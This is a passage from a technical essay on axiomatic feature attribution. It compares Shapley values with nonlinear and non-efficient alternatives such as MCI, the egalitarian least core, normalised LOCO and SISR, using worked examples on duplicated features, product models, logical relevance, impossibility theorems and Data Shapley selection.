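To prove this, we take any coalition S and remove every feature outside S except i. In the smaller dataset, the score of i must be at least v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). By elimination, its score in the full dataset is at least as large. This holds for every S, so the score is at least the maximum of these differences, and minimalism makes it equal to that maximum.

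A maximum is not linear because different games can reach it at different coalitions. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, give an example with two cases, here two patients, and two features, a and b:

| Features known | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a and b | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

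Feature a adds most for patient 1 when b is already known, and for patient 2 when a is used alone. Its MCI score is 1 for each patient, but in the averaged game it always adds 0.5, so it scores 0.5. Feature b scores 2 and 1 for the two patients, an average of 1.5, but scores 1 in the averaged game. (The paper gives b's average as 1.25, an arithmetic error that doesn't affect the argument.) The Shapley scores are 0.5 for a and 1 for b, whether we average the patients' scores or score the averaged game.

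Harel and colleagues require a feature's score for the whole dataset to be the average of its scores for single cases, and they prove that no score can satisfy this together with the MCI axioms. They motivate the requirement with a model of loan repayment, where it would be confusing if age were crucial overall but irrelevant to every borrower. MCI avoids this through a property much weaker than linearity. Its score for a sum of games is never more than the sum of its scores for the individual games, so a feature that scores 0 for every borrower also scores 0 overall.

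MCI is linear when features have diminishing returns. Each feature then adds the most when it comes first, so its MCI score is v({i}), and its score in a sum of games is the sum of its scores in each game. MCI is nonlinear only if some features are more useful in combination.

### Duplicated features

Catav and colleagues illustrate the problem with three independent binary features, each equally likely to be true or false. The outcome is true if feature 1 is true and at least one of features 2 and 3 is true. The value of a coalition is the information it gives about the outcome, in bits. They then add three exact copies of feature 1. The table gives their Shapley scores, with the MCI scores worked out from the definition:

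| Feature | Shapley, no copies | Shapley, with copies | MCI, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (and each copy) | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

With the copies, the Shapley value ranks features 2 and 3 above feature 1, although the relation between the features and the outcome hasn't changed. A copy of feature 1 adds nothing if another copy comes before it in the ordering, so the four copies share the credit. Features 2 and 3 gain because they are more informative once feature 1 is known, and some copy of feature 1 now usually comes before them.

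Efficiency and symmetry are enough to divide the credit among copies, even without linearity. If a dataset contains only k copies of one feature, worth 1 together, each copy must score 1/k. MCI avoids this by giving up efficiency. Its scores add up to 1.25 without the copies and 3.5 with them, although all the features together provide only 0.95 bits, so the scores can rank features but can't be read as shares of the total. MCI satisfies symmetry and strong monotonicity, so by Young's theorem it must violate efficiency.

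Linearity does matter if the score should also detect interactions. In the dataset of k copies, a copy adds something only to the empty coalition. A semivalue weights coalitions by their size, so it can give each copy the full score of 1 for any k only by putting all its weight on the empty coalition. It then scores each feature i by v({i}), its value alone, and misses interactions. For example, if the outcome is true when exactly one of two independent features is true, neither feature provides any information alone, so both score 0. MCI gives both a score of 1 bit, with or without copies. So no semivalue can both ignore duplicates and detect interactions, but MCI does both because it isn't linear.

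### Experiments with MCI

The published version of *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Fu and colleagues, 2021) compares MCI with SAGE and with Shapley values computed from retrained models. In one test, the outcome is 3A + 2B + C, where A, B and C are independent random variables. The dataset contains 12 noisy copies of A, 4 of B and 1 of C, and a good score should rank the copies of A highest and the copy of C lowest.

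Another test predicts cancer subtype from the genes of 571 breast cancer patients. The dataset has 50 genes, 10 of which are known to be linked to breast cancer. Catav and colleagues check whether each score ranks those 10 near the top, using NDCG, a measure that equals 1 for a perfect ranking and gives more weight to the highest positions. They also replace the other 40 genes with random samples and measure how much the order of the 10 known genes changes.

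| Test | MCI | Shapley | SAGE | Each feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies, rank correlation with the true order | 0.68 | −0.68 | −0.68 | 0.68 |
| Known genes, NDCG of the top 3 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Known genes, NDCG of the top 20 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Change in order when other genes vary | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.28 | not reported |

In the first row, 0.68 is about the highest possible value, because the true order treats all copies of a variable as tied while their estimated scores differ slightly. The Shapley value and SAGE therefore reverse the order completely. But scoring each feature alone does as well as MCI there and almost as well on the genes. Catav and colleagues infer that the genes have no significant interactions that a logistic regression could detect. These tests support giving up efficiency but provide little evidence about linearity.

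A test with interactions is more relevant to linearity. In it, the outcome is the sign of the product of three variables, and the dataset contains three noisy copies of one of them. Each feature scores 0 on its own, and MCI is the only score tested that doesn't reduce the importance of the copied variable.

Catav and colleagues also used records of 7,889 patients with bloodstream infections to predict death, with v as the area under the ROC curve. After they added five blood measurements related to the red blood cell count, the count's MCI score rose by 32%, while its Shapley and SAGE scores fell by nearly half. In the 2020 version, they made three copies of the top feature in each of six public datasets. MCI scores barely changed, while the copied feature's Shapley score always fell, though it ranked below first in only two of the datasets.

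Estimating a maximum is harder than estimating an average. A useless feature will usually appear to help some coalition by chance, and MCI bases the feature's score on that coalition, whereas chance errors partly cancel in the Shapley value. Trying only some of the coalitions lowers the score instead, since it can miss the best one. Catav and colleagues prove that the scores approach their true values with enough data, but the amount their proof requires grows with the number of features. MCI also can't use SAGE's shortcut of taking a different random example for each order, because the largest change in loss on any single example would mostly reflect an unusual case.

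### Axioms for statistical importance

The statisticians Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, criticise the Shapley axioms from another direction. They object that:

- the axioms refer to every subset of features, though most subsets give poor models that nobody would use;
- efficiency requires importance to add up, which is hard to justify when features interact;
- a score such as 7.2 has no clear meaning;
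- correlation between features distorts the scores;
- the scores are expensive to compute.

They list linearity among the axioms, but none of these objections is to it. The first objection also applies to MCI, because MCI's maximum may come from a very poor model.

Verdinelli and Wasserman want a score that describes how the expected outcome depends on a feature. They propose three axioms, none of which involves sums of games. A feature should score 0 exactly when the expected outcome, as a function of all the features, doesn't depend on it. The score shouldn't depend on how the feature is correlated with the others. And in a linear model, the score should be the feature's squared coefficient, β².

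Verdinelli and Wasserman start from LOCO ("leave out covariates"), the leave-one-out score for features. LOCO is the increase in squared error when the best model can't use feature j, and it equals the variance of the outcome times the drop in R². In a linear model, it is β² multiplied by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. If β = 3 and that part is 0.1, LOCO is 0.9, which makes the feature look minor only because the others can replace it. Verdinelli and Wasserman divide LOCO by the 0.1 and get 9, the squared coefficient.

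This normalised LOCO satisfies linearity but not efficiency, while MCI satisfies neither. The divisor depends on the features and not on the outcome, so for a given set of features, each feature's score is its leave-one-out score multiplied by a constant. If two outcomes have their own games on the same features, a feature's score in the sum of the games is therefore the sum of its scores in each. One drawback is that β² depends on units. Measuring height in metres instead of centimetres multiplies its importance by 10,000 unless the analyst standardises the features first, whereas SAGE scores don't change. Verdinelli and Wasserman acknowledge that their third axiom is debatable.

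Normalised LOCO still doesn't remove the effect of correlation in nonlinear models. Another version, decorrelated LOCO, estimates what the score would be if the feature were independent of the others, and it satisfies all three axioms. But the analyst then has to predict outcomes for combinations of features that hardly ever occur, such as a very tall person with a very low weight. In one simulation, the estimates were much too small. Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore recommend normalised LOCO as the simplest and most reliable choice.

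Their approach and MCI disagree most about a feature with a coefficient of zero that is perfectly correlated with useful ones. Suppose there are d identical features with variance 1, and the outcome is γ times the sum of all but the first, plus noise. The first feature's MCI score is γ²(d − 1)², the variance it can explain alone. Its Shapley score is that divided by d. (Verdinelli and Wasserman give γ²d², which is more than all the features together explain.) They consider any large score misleading here, because the outcome doesn't functionally depend on the first feature. But if the features are always equal in the data, we can't tell from it which one has the zero coefficient. In a similar case, where only one of the identical features has an effect, Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that its importance can't be estimated.

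## A model that multiplies its features

Features that are useful only in combination are also a problem when scores explain single predictions. Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley scores are uninformative for models that are not additive, and their main example is a model that multiplies its features. They attribute this to the scores' additivity, their name for linearity.

### Equal scores for unequal features

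The table compares a model that adds two features with one that multiplies them. The input is (10, 0.1), and the features are independent with mean zero. As before, v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known.

| Features known | x₁ + x₂ | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 10 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.1 | 0 |
| Both | 10.1 | 1 |
| Shapley scores | 10 and 0.1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

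In the sum, x₁ adds 10 and x₂ adds 0.1 whichever comes first, because a linear model with independent features gives an additive game.

For a product of d independent features, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values:

v(S) = (product of xⱼ over j in S) × (product of E[Xⱼ] over j not in S)

Every unknown feature puts a factor of 0 into this expression, so v(S) is 0 unless S contains all the features. When features are added one at a time, the last one therefore adds f(x) and the others add nothing. Each feature comes last in 1/d of the orders, so each gets a score of f(x)/d, whatever its value.

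Kumar and colleagues compare this with applying their rule that doesn't satisfy linearity to a linear model. The rule splits the total equally among the features that are not null. (Their printed formula divides by the number of null features instead of the number of other features, so with two null features out of five, each of the other three would get half of the total.) For the sum in the table, the equal split gives both features 5.05, although x₁ accounts for almost the whole prediction. They conclude that Shapley scores are as uninformative for non-additive models as the equal split is for linear ones, at least for someone who wants to know which change to the input would change the prediction most.

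They also infer that additivity seems necessary for scores to mean anything for an additive model. This doesn't follow, because the equal split is only one nonlinear rule, and a crude one. The egalitarian least core picks the most equal of the allocations that minimize the worst shortfall. For the sum, it gives 10 and 0.1, because each feature must get at least what it achieves alone, and those two amounts use up the total. The same argument works for every additive game.

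### Where the information is lost

The product gives the same game as test point B in the running example, without the null player. Symmetry and efficiency alone set both scores at 1/2, so linearity doesn't cause the equal scores here either. The egalitarian least core therefore also gives each feature 1/2. Giving up efficiency changes the amounts, but the scores stay equal. Leave-one-out, for instance, gives both features 1.

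An asymmetric rule could give the features different scores, but the difference couldn't depend on which feature is larger. The inputs (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) produce the same game, so any rule that uses only the game must assign the same pair of scores to both inputs.

This supports Yan and Procaccia, who call the problem "an artifact of the game setup and not the solution concept". They don't propose a different setup, and leave it to researchers to agree on one.

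Even a change in the features' averages changes the scores. Suppose both features average 1 instead of 0, while the model and the input stay the same. Then v(∅) = 1, v({1}) = 10, v({2}) = 0.1 and v({1, 2}) = 1. The marginal contributions are:

| | Comes first | Comes second | Shapley score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 10 − 1 = 9 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 4.95 |
| x₂ | 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 | 1 − 10 = −9 | −4.95 |

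The prediction equals the average prediction, so the scores add up to 0. They correctly show that a high x₁ and a low x₂ offset each other. The egalitarian least core gives the same two scores.

To see why the averages matter, let μᵢ be the average of feature i and zᵢ its distance from that average. The scores for the product of two features are then

φ₁ = μ₂z₁ + z₁z₂/2

φ₂ = μ₁z₂ + z₁z₂/2

The first term is the feature's effect when the other feature is at its average. The second is half of the interaction, which the Shapley value always divides equally between the two features. When both averages are zero, only the interaction is left, and this is the one part of the prediction for which Shapley scores can't tell the two features apart. Most non-additive models have other parts too, so the example doesn't support a conclusion about non-additive models in general.

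The choice of players also matters. Suppose a developer computes x₃ = x₁x₂ and gives the model all three features, and the model returns x₃. Its predictions are the same as before. If we fill in unknown features without regard to the known ones, x₃ gets the whole score of 1. If we use the known features to predict the unknown ones, x₃ gets the credit unless x₁ and x₂ both come before it in the ordering, so the scores are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Kumar and colleagues use a similar engineered feature to criticise the first method, because it runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data, in which x₃ is not the product of x₁ and x₂.

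### Whether the equal split is wrong

The equal scores are also defensible. The electric force between two particles is proportional to the product of their charges. If charges average zero, replacing either charge with the average removes the force, even if one charge is a hundred times the other. Neither particle can produce the force alone, so an equal split seems fair to someone asking why there is a force at all.

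It is less helpful for someone who wants to change the force. At (10, 0.1), adding 1 to x₁ raises the product from 1 to 1.1, while adding 1 to x₂ raises it to 11. For this purpose the smaller feature matters more, the opposite of what a linear model's scores would lead us to expect. But raising either feature by 10% raises the product by 10%, so someone who thinks in percentages would again want equal scores. To say that the scores should differ, we have to choose among these questions.

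Even when a model is additive, Shapley scores can mislead readers about how changing a feature would affect the prediction. Kumar and colleagues give another example, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where the single feature x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 0, so a person with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2 and a score of 2. A reader might take the positive score to mean that raising x further would raise the prediction, but the prediction is already at its maximum. Because there is only one feature, every efficient rule gives this same score, so an efficient rule without linearity would be no better as a guide to action.

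### Logarithms and interactions

Taking logarithms is an obvious fix for products because it turns multiplication into addition. When both features average 1, the four values of the game are 1, 10, 0.1 and 1, and their base-10 logarithms are 0, 1, −1 and 0. This new game is additive, with scores of 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. These scores mean that x₁ multiplies the prediction by 10 and x₂ divides it by 10, which is clearer than the scores without logarithms, 4.95 and −4.95.

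When the features average zero, three of the four values are 0 and have no logarithm. Transforming the values some other way doesn't help, because those three would still be equal and the features still interchangeable. With logarithms, a developer also could no longer add up scores over the trees of an ensemble, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms.

Another repair is to report the interaction separately. For two features it is

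v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

With averages of 1, the interaction is 1 − 10 − 0.1 + 1 = −8.1. An explanation with interaction scores would list 9 for x₁ alone, −0.9 for x₂ alone and −8.1 for the pair. The Shapley value instead adds half of −8.1 to each feature's score. With averages of zero, the explanation would list 0, 0 and 1. A reader could then see that neither feature has any effect alone, but still not which is larger. These scores are still linear, because the interaction is a weighted sum of values of v, but they no longer give a single number per feature.

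Jialai She's *Beyond Additivity* (2025) lists several drawbacks of this approach. Researchers have proposed many definitions of interaction scores, and the usual properties don't single one out. The scores take a lot of computation, and large groups of features are hard to interpret. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs and over a million larger groups. Some apparent interactions may also come from noise or from correlation between features.

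Kumar and colleagues proposed a more modest addition in 2021, the Shapley residual. A feature's residual is zero if the feature adds the same amount to every coalition. A large residual means that the amount varies a lot, which can't be seen from the score alone. In the product with averages of zero, each feature adds 0 on its own and 1 when the other is already included, so both have the same nonzero residual. The residuals show that 1/2 shouldn't be read as either feature's separate effect, but they don't rank the features.

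### Learning a scale on which the game is additive

*Beyond Additivity* generalizes the logarithm repair with a method called Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression (SISR). SISR learns the transformation from the values of the game, so the user doesn't have to know that the model is a product.

SISR starts from the fact that Shapley scores are the solution to a regression. Among all additive games that match v on the empty and the full coalition, the Shapley scores give the one closest to v in weighted squared error. SISR replaces v with an unknown increasing function T of v, and minimises

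Σ_S w(S) [T(v(S)) − Σ_{j∈S} γⱼ]²

where v(∅) = T(0) = 0 and γⱼ is the score of feature j on the transformed scale. The weights are w(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)], where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The user sets the largest number of scores that may differ from zero, and the squares of the scores must add up to 1, since otherwise T = 0 and γ = 0 would fit perfectly.

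The algorithm alternates between two steps. With the scores fixed, it finds the increasing T that fits best. With T fixed, it adjusts the scores to reduce the error, keeps the largest ones and rescales them. She proves that adjusting the scores never makes the fit worse, but this doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finds the best fit overall.

For the product with averages of 1, subtracting the baseline gives the values 0, 9, −0.9 and 0. The function T(v) = log(1 + v) makes this game additive, and the two scores are equal and opposite. For the product with averages of zero, SISR doesn't determine the scores. Each feature alone has the value 0, so the errors for the single features are γ₁² and γ₂². These always add up to 1, so equal scores fit no better than unequal ones.

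In simulations with ten features, SISR recovered six different transformations closely. It also handled a game in which a coalition is worth as much as its best member. When only 3 of up to 25 features mattered, it found all three at low and moderate noise, but 62% to 81% of them at the highest noise level.

She then used real data to score features over whole datasets, with two versions of v for each of three models. One version was an ordinary measure of performance, and the other was an exponential function of that measure.

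| Dataset | Change in Shapley scores under the exponential version | SISR scores |
|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Distance to employment centres goes from minor to leading; several features turn negative | Nearly the same |
| German credit | The negative score of residence duration grows almost fourfold | Near zero for residence duration both times |
| Diabetes | Number of pregnancies turns negative; many features nearly match glucose | Nearly the same |

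These results show how much Shapley scores depend on the scale of v, but they are weak evidence that the SISR scores are right. In all three cases, the exponential version ranks the coalitions in the same order as the ordinary one. SISR allows any increasing T, so apart from its starting point it uses only this order, which makes its scores stable by design.

The order of the coalitions can also leave a wide range of possible scores. In the house-price example, the floor area alone raises the prediction more than the district alone, and the two together raise it most. Any two positive scores fit this order as long as the area's is larger, so SISR can't determine whether the area matters slightly more or ten times more. With many features, there are many more coalitions to compare, so the order narrows the scores down further.

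Prostate cancer data provide a better test, because SISR and the Shapley value disagree about one feature with v held fixed. The task is to predict tumour volume from eight clinical measurements, with R² as the value. The Shapley value ranks seminal vesicle invasion third, with over 10% of the total importance, while SISR gives it almost none. The argument for SISR's result is that standard variable-selection methods drop this feature and its p-value in the full regression is 0.6. But those checks measure what the feature adds once all the others are known. The feature may still predict tumour volume well on its own, and the Shapley value counts that too.

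### Features that cannot affect the prediction

A second line of criticism uses models with yes-or-no features and outputs. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) judges a score by whether it agrees with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Otherwise it is irrelevant.

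One of their functions can describe a lender that approves small loans for people with a steady income and large loans for people who own a house. All eight combinations of loan size, income and house are equally likely. The lender refuses an applicant who owns a house but wants a small loan and has no steady income. The small loan and the lack of a steady income guarantee the refusal, so the house is irrelevant, yet its Shapley score is 1/8. If the same applicant had a steady income, the lender would approve the loan. Loan size would then be relevant, because a small loan and a steady income guarantee approval, but its score would be 0.

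The house's score doesn't violate the null-player property, because learning about the house when nothing else is known about the applicant raises the expected approval rate from 1/2 to 3/4. Loan size scores 0 for the approved applicant because its effects cancel. Learning that the loan is small raises the expected rate by 1/4 if only the income is known, and lowers it by 1/4 if only the house is known. The scores measure how learning a feature changes the expected approval rate, whereas a feature's relevance depends on which features guarantee the decision.

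Unlike the product, this example distinguishes the linear rule from the nonlinear one. For the refused applicant, the egalitarian least core gives −1/4 to loan size, −1/4 to income and 0 to the house. For the approved applicant, it gives 1/8 to loan size, 1/4 to income and 1/8 to the house. These scores agree with relevance in both cases.

The Shapley value can give an irrelevant feature the largest score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a function of four features that is 1 if feature 4 is 1 and exactly one of the other three is 0, and 0 otherwise. When all four features are 1, the output is 0. The first three features guarantee this, so feature 4 is irrelevant, but its Shapley score is the largest in absolute value. The table shows scores from the Shapley value and the egalitarian least core, each calculated for the expected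 output and for the probability that the output is 0.

| Rule and value explained | Features 1 to 3, each | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley, expected output | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Shapley, probability of 0 | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Egalitarian least core, expected output | −0.15 | 0.25 |
| Egalitarian least core, probability of 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

The two games contain the same information with opposite signs. Because Shapley scores are linear, only their signs change from one game to the other. Without linearity, feature 4 is either the most important feature or completely unimportant, depending on whether the user asks about an output of 1 or of 0. This is a practical problem for anyone explaining a two-class classifier.

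Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with such misleading scores exist for arbitrarily many features. They also give lower bounds, which they call fairly loose, on the number of such functions. For five features, the bound guarantees that a relevant feature scores 0 in at least 14 of more than 4 billion functions. The proofs therefore show that the problem can occur in large models, but not that it is common.

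Approximating Shapley scores is a separate problem. On six public datasets, Huang and Marques-Silva compared the ranking from the SHAP software with the ranking from exact Shapley scores. The two rankings agreed completely for only 113 of 3,200 inputs.

### Changing the game and keeping the Shapley value

Huang and Marques-Silva first took these examples as a reason to abandon Shapley scores for explanations, but later changed their minds. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), written with Létoffé, they attribute the problem solely to the game and propose new games to use with the same Shapley value.

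A small regression model from Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, supports this diagnosis. With one parameter set to 1, its predictions are:

| x₁ | x₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), knowing x₁ alone guarantees the prediction of 1, so x₂ is irrelevant. The expected prediction is 0 with nothing known, 1 with x₁ known, 2 with x₂ known and 1 with both known. Feature x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so its Shapley score is 0, and x₂ gets the full score of 1. The egalitarian least core gives the same scores, so replacing the scoring rule wouldn't help here. A larger parameter can make the score of x₂ arbitrarily large.

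Marques-Silva and colleagues look to the study of voting power for a better game. Researchers in that field have used the Shapley value since 1954. In a voting game, a coalition is worth 1 if it can win and 0 if it can't. In the corresponding game for a model, a set of features is worth 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the regression model, this game gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0.

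In a game of this kind, an irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so it is a null player and scores 0. A relevant feature does so at least once and never does the reverse, so its Shapley score is positive. For the refused loan applicant, the scores are 1/2 for loan size, 1/2 for income and 0 for the house. For the approved applicant, they are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The egalitarian least core does worse for the approved applicant, because it gives income the whole score and the other two features 0, although both are relevant. They score 0 because loan size and the house can replace each other.

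*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) instead scores features directly from the minimal sufficient sets, with other indices from the study of voting. It rules out the Shapley value because the formula also uses sets that are not minimal. However, the minimal sets determine the whole game, and therefore its Shapley value, because a set is sufficient exactly when it contains one of them.

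The new game doesn't resolve the dispute over products, because each factor still scores 1/2 at (10, 0.1), where neither alone guarantees the prediction. It does give a sensible answer at (0, 5). The zero guarantees a product of 0, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0, whereas the expected-prediction game gives both features 0 when both features average zero.

Respecting relevance also makes scores harder to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that for a certain class of logical circuits, a program can compute the usual Shapley scores quickly, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Scores that are zero exactly for irrelevant features would show which features are relevant, so no fast algorithm can compute them for these circuits unless P = NP. For tree ensembles, developers can no longer get the scores by adding them up over the trees. The Shapley value is still linear,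 but the ensemble's game is no longer the sum of the trees' games, because whether some features guarantee the ensemble's prediction doesn't depend only on what they guarantee for each tree.

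## Different models with the same scores

Two models can respond in opposite ways to a change in a feature and still give that feature the same score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) builds a theorem on this fact. The theorem applies to every method that is "complete and linear", where "complete" means efficient. These methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's sensitivity to a feature along the straight line from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the feature's actual and reference values. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* cites the theorem as evidence against linearity, so the theorem's definition of "linear" matters.

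### One feature and three models

Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from the dose of a drug. Doses from 0 to 4 are equally common in the baseline data, and the patient takes a dose of 2. The table shows the risk that three possible models predict at each dose.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average | Score at dose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
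| Falling | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Flat | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

With a single feature, efficiency fixes the score at the prediction minus the average, which is 1 for all three models. But raising the dose from 2 to 3 raises the risk in the rising model, lowers it in the falling model and leaves it unchanged in the flat one. A doctor who sees only the score can't tell which will happen.

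The score can even have the wrong sign. If the rising model predicted 7 at dose 0 and 8 at dose 4, its average would be 6 and the score would be −1, although its predictions from dose 1 to dose 3 would be unchanged.

### The theorem as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user of the scores as someone testing a hypothesis about the model. In the example, the null hypothesis could be that the risk doesn't rise when the dose goes from 2 to 3, and the alternative that it does. The user sees only the scores for one input and rejects the null hypothesis with probability h(scores), where h can be any function with values between 0 and 1. Let F₀ be the set of models for which the null hypothesis is true, and F₁ the set for which the alternative is true. Then

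specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(scores of f) for any f in F₀

sensitivity = the lowest value of h(scores of f) for any f in F₁

A user who ignores the scores and rejects with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p, which add up to 1, compared with 2 for a perfect test.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the class of models is rich enough that one can change a model away from the input without changing it near the input. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but straight lines do not. If the risk were a straight line in the dose, the score would be the slope times the distance from the average dose, so one could calculate the slope from the score at any dose except the average. The second assumption is that the baseline data include values outside the range that the hypothesis is about. Otherwise, changing the model there wouldn't affect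 its average output on the baseline data.

Under these assumptions, Theorem 3.3 states that for every complete and linear method and every test h,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

One model from each set is enough to show this if both have the same scores s, as the falling and rising models do. The specificity is then at most 1 − h(s) and the sensitivity is at most h(s), so their sum is at most 1.

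Specificity and sensitivity usually describe how often a test is right over many cases. In the theorem they describe the worst case, so even for a test that works for nearly all models, they can add up to the same total as for a coin toss. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that SHAP scores are usually misleading about local changes. But it is easy to find models for which the score's sign often doesn't match the direction of the model's response. If f(x) = |x| and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the score is |x| − 1/2, and its sign differs from the slope's for half of all inputs.

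Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once the user's question is precise, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than more complex attribution methods. In the dose example, evaluating the model at doses 2 and 3 answers the doctor's question.

### What "linear" means in the theorem

Definition 3.2 in the paper concerns only additive models. If f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), a linear method must give feature j the same score that feature j would get as the only feature of the model f_j. The definition does not restrict the scores for models with interactions, so a rule can satisfy it without being linear on all games.

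The theorem applies to the egalitarian least core, even though this rule violates linearity. The rule is efficient, and in an additive game it gives each feature exactly what that feature adds alone. An additive model gives an additive game when unknown features are filled in without regard to the known ones.

Conversely, a rule can be linear on all games and still fail the definition if the game uses known features to predict unknown ones. Suppose f(x) = x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. Both features average 0 and equal 1 for the input being explained. Either feature alone is enough to determine the prediction, so the Shapley value gives each 1/2. The definition requires 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The paper's appendix covers only the version of SHAP that ignores correlations, and that version satisfies the definition.

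The proof also needs less than full efficiency, because it applies efficiency only to the one-feature parts f_j of an additive model. It requires only that feature j gets f_j(x_j) minus the average of f_j in such a model. Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value meet this requirement, although neither is efficient. The largest marginal contribution, which is neither efficient nor linear, also meets it because all of a feature's marginal contributions are equal in an additive game.

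Requiring only that the scores in additive models add up to the right total wouldn't be enough. With two features, a method could give more of the total to x₁ if the model rises near the input and more to x₂ if it falls. A user who knew this could tell from the scores whether the model rises or falls.

For a scoring rule that uses only the game, though, the conclusion holds even if the rule has no other properties. The rising and falling models give the same game, with a value of 4 when the dose is unknown and 5 when it is known, so any such rule, linear or not, gives both models the same scores. This remains true if we add features that both models ignore, since the value of a coalition still depends only on whether it contains the dose. Even a doctor who saw all the values of the game couldn't predict the effect of a higher dose. As with the model that multiplies its features, the problem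 arises when someone defines the game. The theorem's definitions matter only for methods that use more than the game, such as Integrated Gradients.

### Choosing training data from scores

In data selection, the game's values do determine which training set is better. Developers often keep the k training examples with the highest Data Shapley scores and hope that these make the best training set of that size. In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) ask whether the scores justify this. They adapt the test of Bilodeau and colleagues so that the user must decide from the scores alone whether v(S₁) ≥ v(S₂) for two training sets S₁ and S₂. They prove that sensitivity and specificity again add up to at most 1 for any two different sets that are neither empty nor the full dataset.

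In their example, the validation set contains equal amounts of data from three sources, A, B and C, and three clients hold training data. Either each client has data from a different source, or clients 1 and 2 each have data from both A and B while client 3 has data from C.

| Clients chosen | A different source each | Clients 1 and 2 both hold A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
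| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value gives each client 1/3 in both cases. A buyer who can afford data from two clients should avoid the pairing of clients 1 and 2 in the second case, but can't tell this from the scores.

The egalitarian least core has the same problem. In the second case, clients 1 and 3 can achieve 1 without client 2, so client 2 gets at most the permitted shortfall e. Client 2 can achieve 2/3 alone, so it gets at least 2/3 − e. The smallest possible e is therefore 1/3, which gives client 2 exactly 1/3. Client 1 gets 1/3 by the same argument, which leaves 1/3 for client 3.

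The two columns differ by 1/3 for every coalition that contains exactly one of clients 1 and 2. Wang and colleagues use differences of this kind to prove their theorem. For any group T of at least two players, let a coalition be worth 1 if it contains exactly one member of T, and 0 otherwise. When players join in random order, the first member of T adds 1 and the second subtracts 1. Each member is as likely to come first as second, so all Shapley scores are 0. By linearity, adding any multiple of this game to another game changes the values of coalitions without changing the scores. A large enough multiple of a suitable game changes which of S₁ and S₂ has the higher value.

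The proof needs at least three players. With two, the difference between their Shapley scores equals the difference between what each achieves alone. Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to other semivalues, including leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value, but the extension has an exception for leave-one-out. If S₁ lacks only example 1 and S₂ lacks only example 2, then v(S₁) − v(S₂) is the leave-one-out score of example 2 minus that of example 1, so the scores determine which set is better.

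A similar argument works for the egalitarian least core. Any list of scores for three or more players is produced by the additive game with those contributions. Lowering the value of any one coalition other than the full set, by any amount, doesn't change the scores, because the minimums for the other coalitions still leave only one allocation in the core. But lowering either v(S₁) or v(S₂) far enough makes the other coalition better. A user who sees only the least-core scores therefore can't do better than chance in the worst case either.

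### When the highest-scoring examples are a good choice

The worst case includes games that no learning algorithm would produce. Wang and colleagues give two conditions under which choosing the highest-scoring examples is optimal.

One result applies to datasets with k clean examples and some bad ones, such as mislabelled cases. If replacing a bad example with a clean one never makes the model worse, the clean examples have the k highest Shapley scores and form the best set of size k. This is because the difference between two examples' scores is a weighted sum, with positive weights, of the gains from replacing one with the other. The result does not help someone choose which half of the clean examples to keep.

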